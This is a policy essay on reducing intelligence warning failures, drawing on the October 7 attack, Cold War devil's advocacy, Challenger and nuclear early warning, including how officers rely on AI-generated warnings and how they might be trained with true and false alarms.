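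*Intelligence Supervision*, a review from the Israeli research institute INSS, discusses a history of the first five decades of the department that criticises military intelligence's work. The historians found that the department's effectiveness depended heavily on how much the head of military intelligence trusted the department's head. That is awkward, because he runs the organisation it criticises. They also argue that the department succeeds by making analysts compete over interpretations, whether or not its own assessments prove correct. Competition may well improve analysis, but without a record of how often the department was right and wrong, nobody can tell whether it has helped Israel distinguish true warnings from false ones.

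After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, CIA director William Colby wanted a devil's advocate for American intelligence. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, recounts how Colby's staff tried one at a meeting of China analysts, then spent most of a year on a proposal that came to nothing. Officials told the staff that role-playing pushes a dissenter towards ever more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with a second view that the agencies had no basis for accepting. The staff also noticed that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect.

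Many of these officials managed the work that a dissenter would have criticised, so their hostility is not surprising. But some accepted the narrower idea of writing up the minority view when it would have very serious consequences if true. This would suit nuclear warning because it reserves the dissenter for cases where a missed danger would do the most harm.

Analysts can also challenge their own thinking with structured techniques, such as playing the enemy, or imagining that an attack has happened and working out what led up to it. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study which found that American reports using these techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. A broader range could help an analyst notice a neglected danger, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate.

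### Direct channels for specialists

The people who know most about a danger are often junior, and their superiors can stop a warning before it reaches the leader. In the earlier example of a chain of four people, about 66 per cent of true warnings and 0.8 per cent of false alarms get through. A channel that bypasses two of the four raises these figures to 81 and 9 per cent, so the leader receives roughly a quarter more true warnings and eleven times as many false ones. The channel therefore mainly lowers the threshold for passing on a warning, unless the specialists who use it judge better than the superiors they bypass.

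Israel had already tried to bring analysts and leaders closer together. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes an electronic system that let military intelligence analysts communicate directly with decision-makers at all levels in almost real time. Kuperwasser considered this one of the system's greatest achievements.

The events of 2023 show that a technical channel is not enough, because people won't use a direct channel much if they need permission or expect punishment. Hanauer and Connell report that a senior commander threatened a border observer with a court martial if she went on talking "nonsense". They also report that Brigadier General Amit Saar, the head of research in military intelligence, says he drafted an emergency letter to the prime minister shortly before Hamas attacked. Saar had obtained permission from two superiors to send it, but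 he was waiting until after the holiday on which the attack took place.

A government could let each specialist send one or two direct warnings a year, without permission and without a penalty for being wrong. The limit would give specialists a reason to save these warnings for their best evidence. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. Intelligence chiefs could also bring a dissenting subordinate whenever they brief leaders. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* calls this idea perfect but impractical.

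### Standards of proof fixed before a crisis

On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, managers drifted into demanding proof that the joint would fail. A written rule could have reminded them which side had the burden of proof. Such a rule can stop people from changing the standard of proof when they have a launch or an offensive to protect, though it doesn't improve the evidence.

A rule of this kind needs words that everyone understands the same way. American intelligence agencies link their terms to percentages, so that "very likely" means roughly 80 per cent, and state their confidence in the judgement separately. Hanauer and Connell think Israeli officials could dismiss reports more easily in 2023 because analysts and observers expressed their concern in so many different ways. Vaguer standards also lead to arguments about what they mean. Copple attended a meeting at which American officers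 spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Lists of warning signs are more precise, but they can preserve a mistaken theory. Israeli commanders and intelligence officers had listed activities that, taken together, would suggest a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. The night before the October 7 attack, Israel learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that an officer known as A. immediately checked the list, but its key element had nothing to do with SIM cards.

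The people who wrote the list had never seen an attack like this one, so they could not test whether the listed signs would appear. A safer rule would let those signs raise an alarm but not let their absence cancel one. It would also require some precaution when officers see something serious that they cannot explain.

### Cheap precautions agreed in advance

Officials who disagree about a warning can agree in advance on what to do if the chance of attack reaches 1, 5 or 20 per cent. Proctor (2024) uses the term "transition warning" for close monitoring of a specific threat to inform decisions about preventive action and existing plans. Copple similarly wants military plans that start on ambiguous warning. This approach lowers the threshold for acting, but only for measures that do little harm if the warning is false.

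Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first Israeli battalions to respond on 7 October, said afterwards that one hour's warning would have changed everything. He said he would have put local security squads on alert, closed the approach roads, and had his soldiers outside and equipped. Hanauer and Connell, who quote him, report that aides woke the chief of staff at 3:30 a.m., about three hours before the attack. If a 0.1 per cent chance of attack was enough to justify a night alert, as it was for recalling air crews in the earlier example, the officers should have ordered one even if "almost zero" meant only a 1 per cent chance.

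An alert might still have carried a hidden risk. According to Israel Hayom, military intelligence thought Hamas might be on alert because it expected an Israeli attack. If so, visible Israeli preparations could have seemed to confirm Hamas's fear. The same misunderstanding between nuclear powers could start a war.

Besides choosing measures that the adversary cannot see, governments can explain the visible ones. They can also set precautions to expire after a fixed time unless someone renews them, so that two alerts do not keep each other going. Regular drills might make the measures look routine, but an adversary would have reason to be wary of drills. Copple describes how Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there before the real attack.

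### Changing how people use an algorithm's warning

Officers could record their own judgement of the sensor data before they see the AI's. Experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance. But an officer who hasn't seen the AI's verdict can't copy it, so if the two agree, that is better evidence that they are right. A colleague who has no earlier answer to defend could then compare the two judgements. These steps would take up some of the few minutes a NORAD team has in total.

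Letting people adjust an algorithm's output could make them more willing to use it, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found with forecasts. But if a sceptical officer could adjust an AI's estimate freely, he could lower it enough to dismiss a true warning. If he could change it by at most 10 percentage points, he could lower an estimate of 90 per cent only to 80, which would still exceed a 50 per cent threshold for dispersing forces. The same limit would prevent him from correcting an AI that was badly wrong, so it increases reliance on the AI whether or not that reliance is justified.

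Feedback on past accuracy could help people tell true warnings from false ones by showing them when the machine is reliable. It can also put people off a good algorithm, as happened with many participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research. Officers should at least see the machine's missed launches and false alarms alongside their own on the same cases. Satellites detect enough real missile launches to make this possible, although none of those launches is a nuclear attack.

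### Practice with true and false warnings

Tao recommended showing operators an AI's failures in training. But if every alarm in training is false, a trainee can get a perfect score by ignoring them all, without learning to examine the evidence. A trainee who keeps that habit in a warning centre will dismiss true warnings too.

No experiment on nuclear warnings, including Tao's, appears to have measured whether this happens. Researchers could train one group only on failures and another on a mixture of true and false warnings, leave a third untrained, and then test all three on both kinds of warning. The responses to true warnings would show whether the first group had learned to check the evidence or had merely begun to ignore warnings.

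Mixed practice could also mislead trainees if half of the alarms are true, because they may come to expect the same in service. If someone puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to 91 per cent. If the real chance before the alarm is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it only to about 1 per cent. Trainers could vary the base rate between exercises and tell trainees what it is each time, so that they learn how much an alarm should change their estimate rather than how often to believe one.

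Realistic practice also requires simulated attacks, which must stay off the live system, unlike the one behind the false alarm of November 1979.
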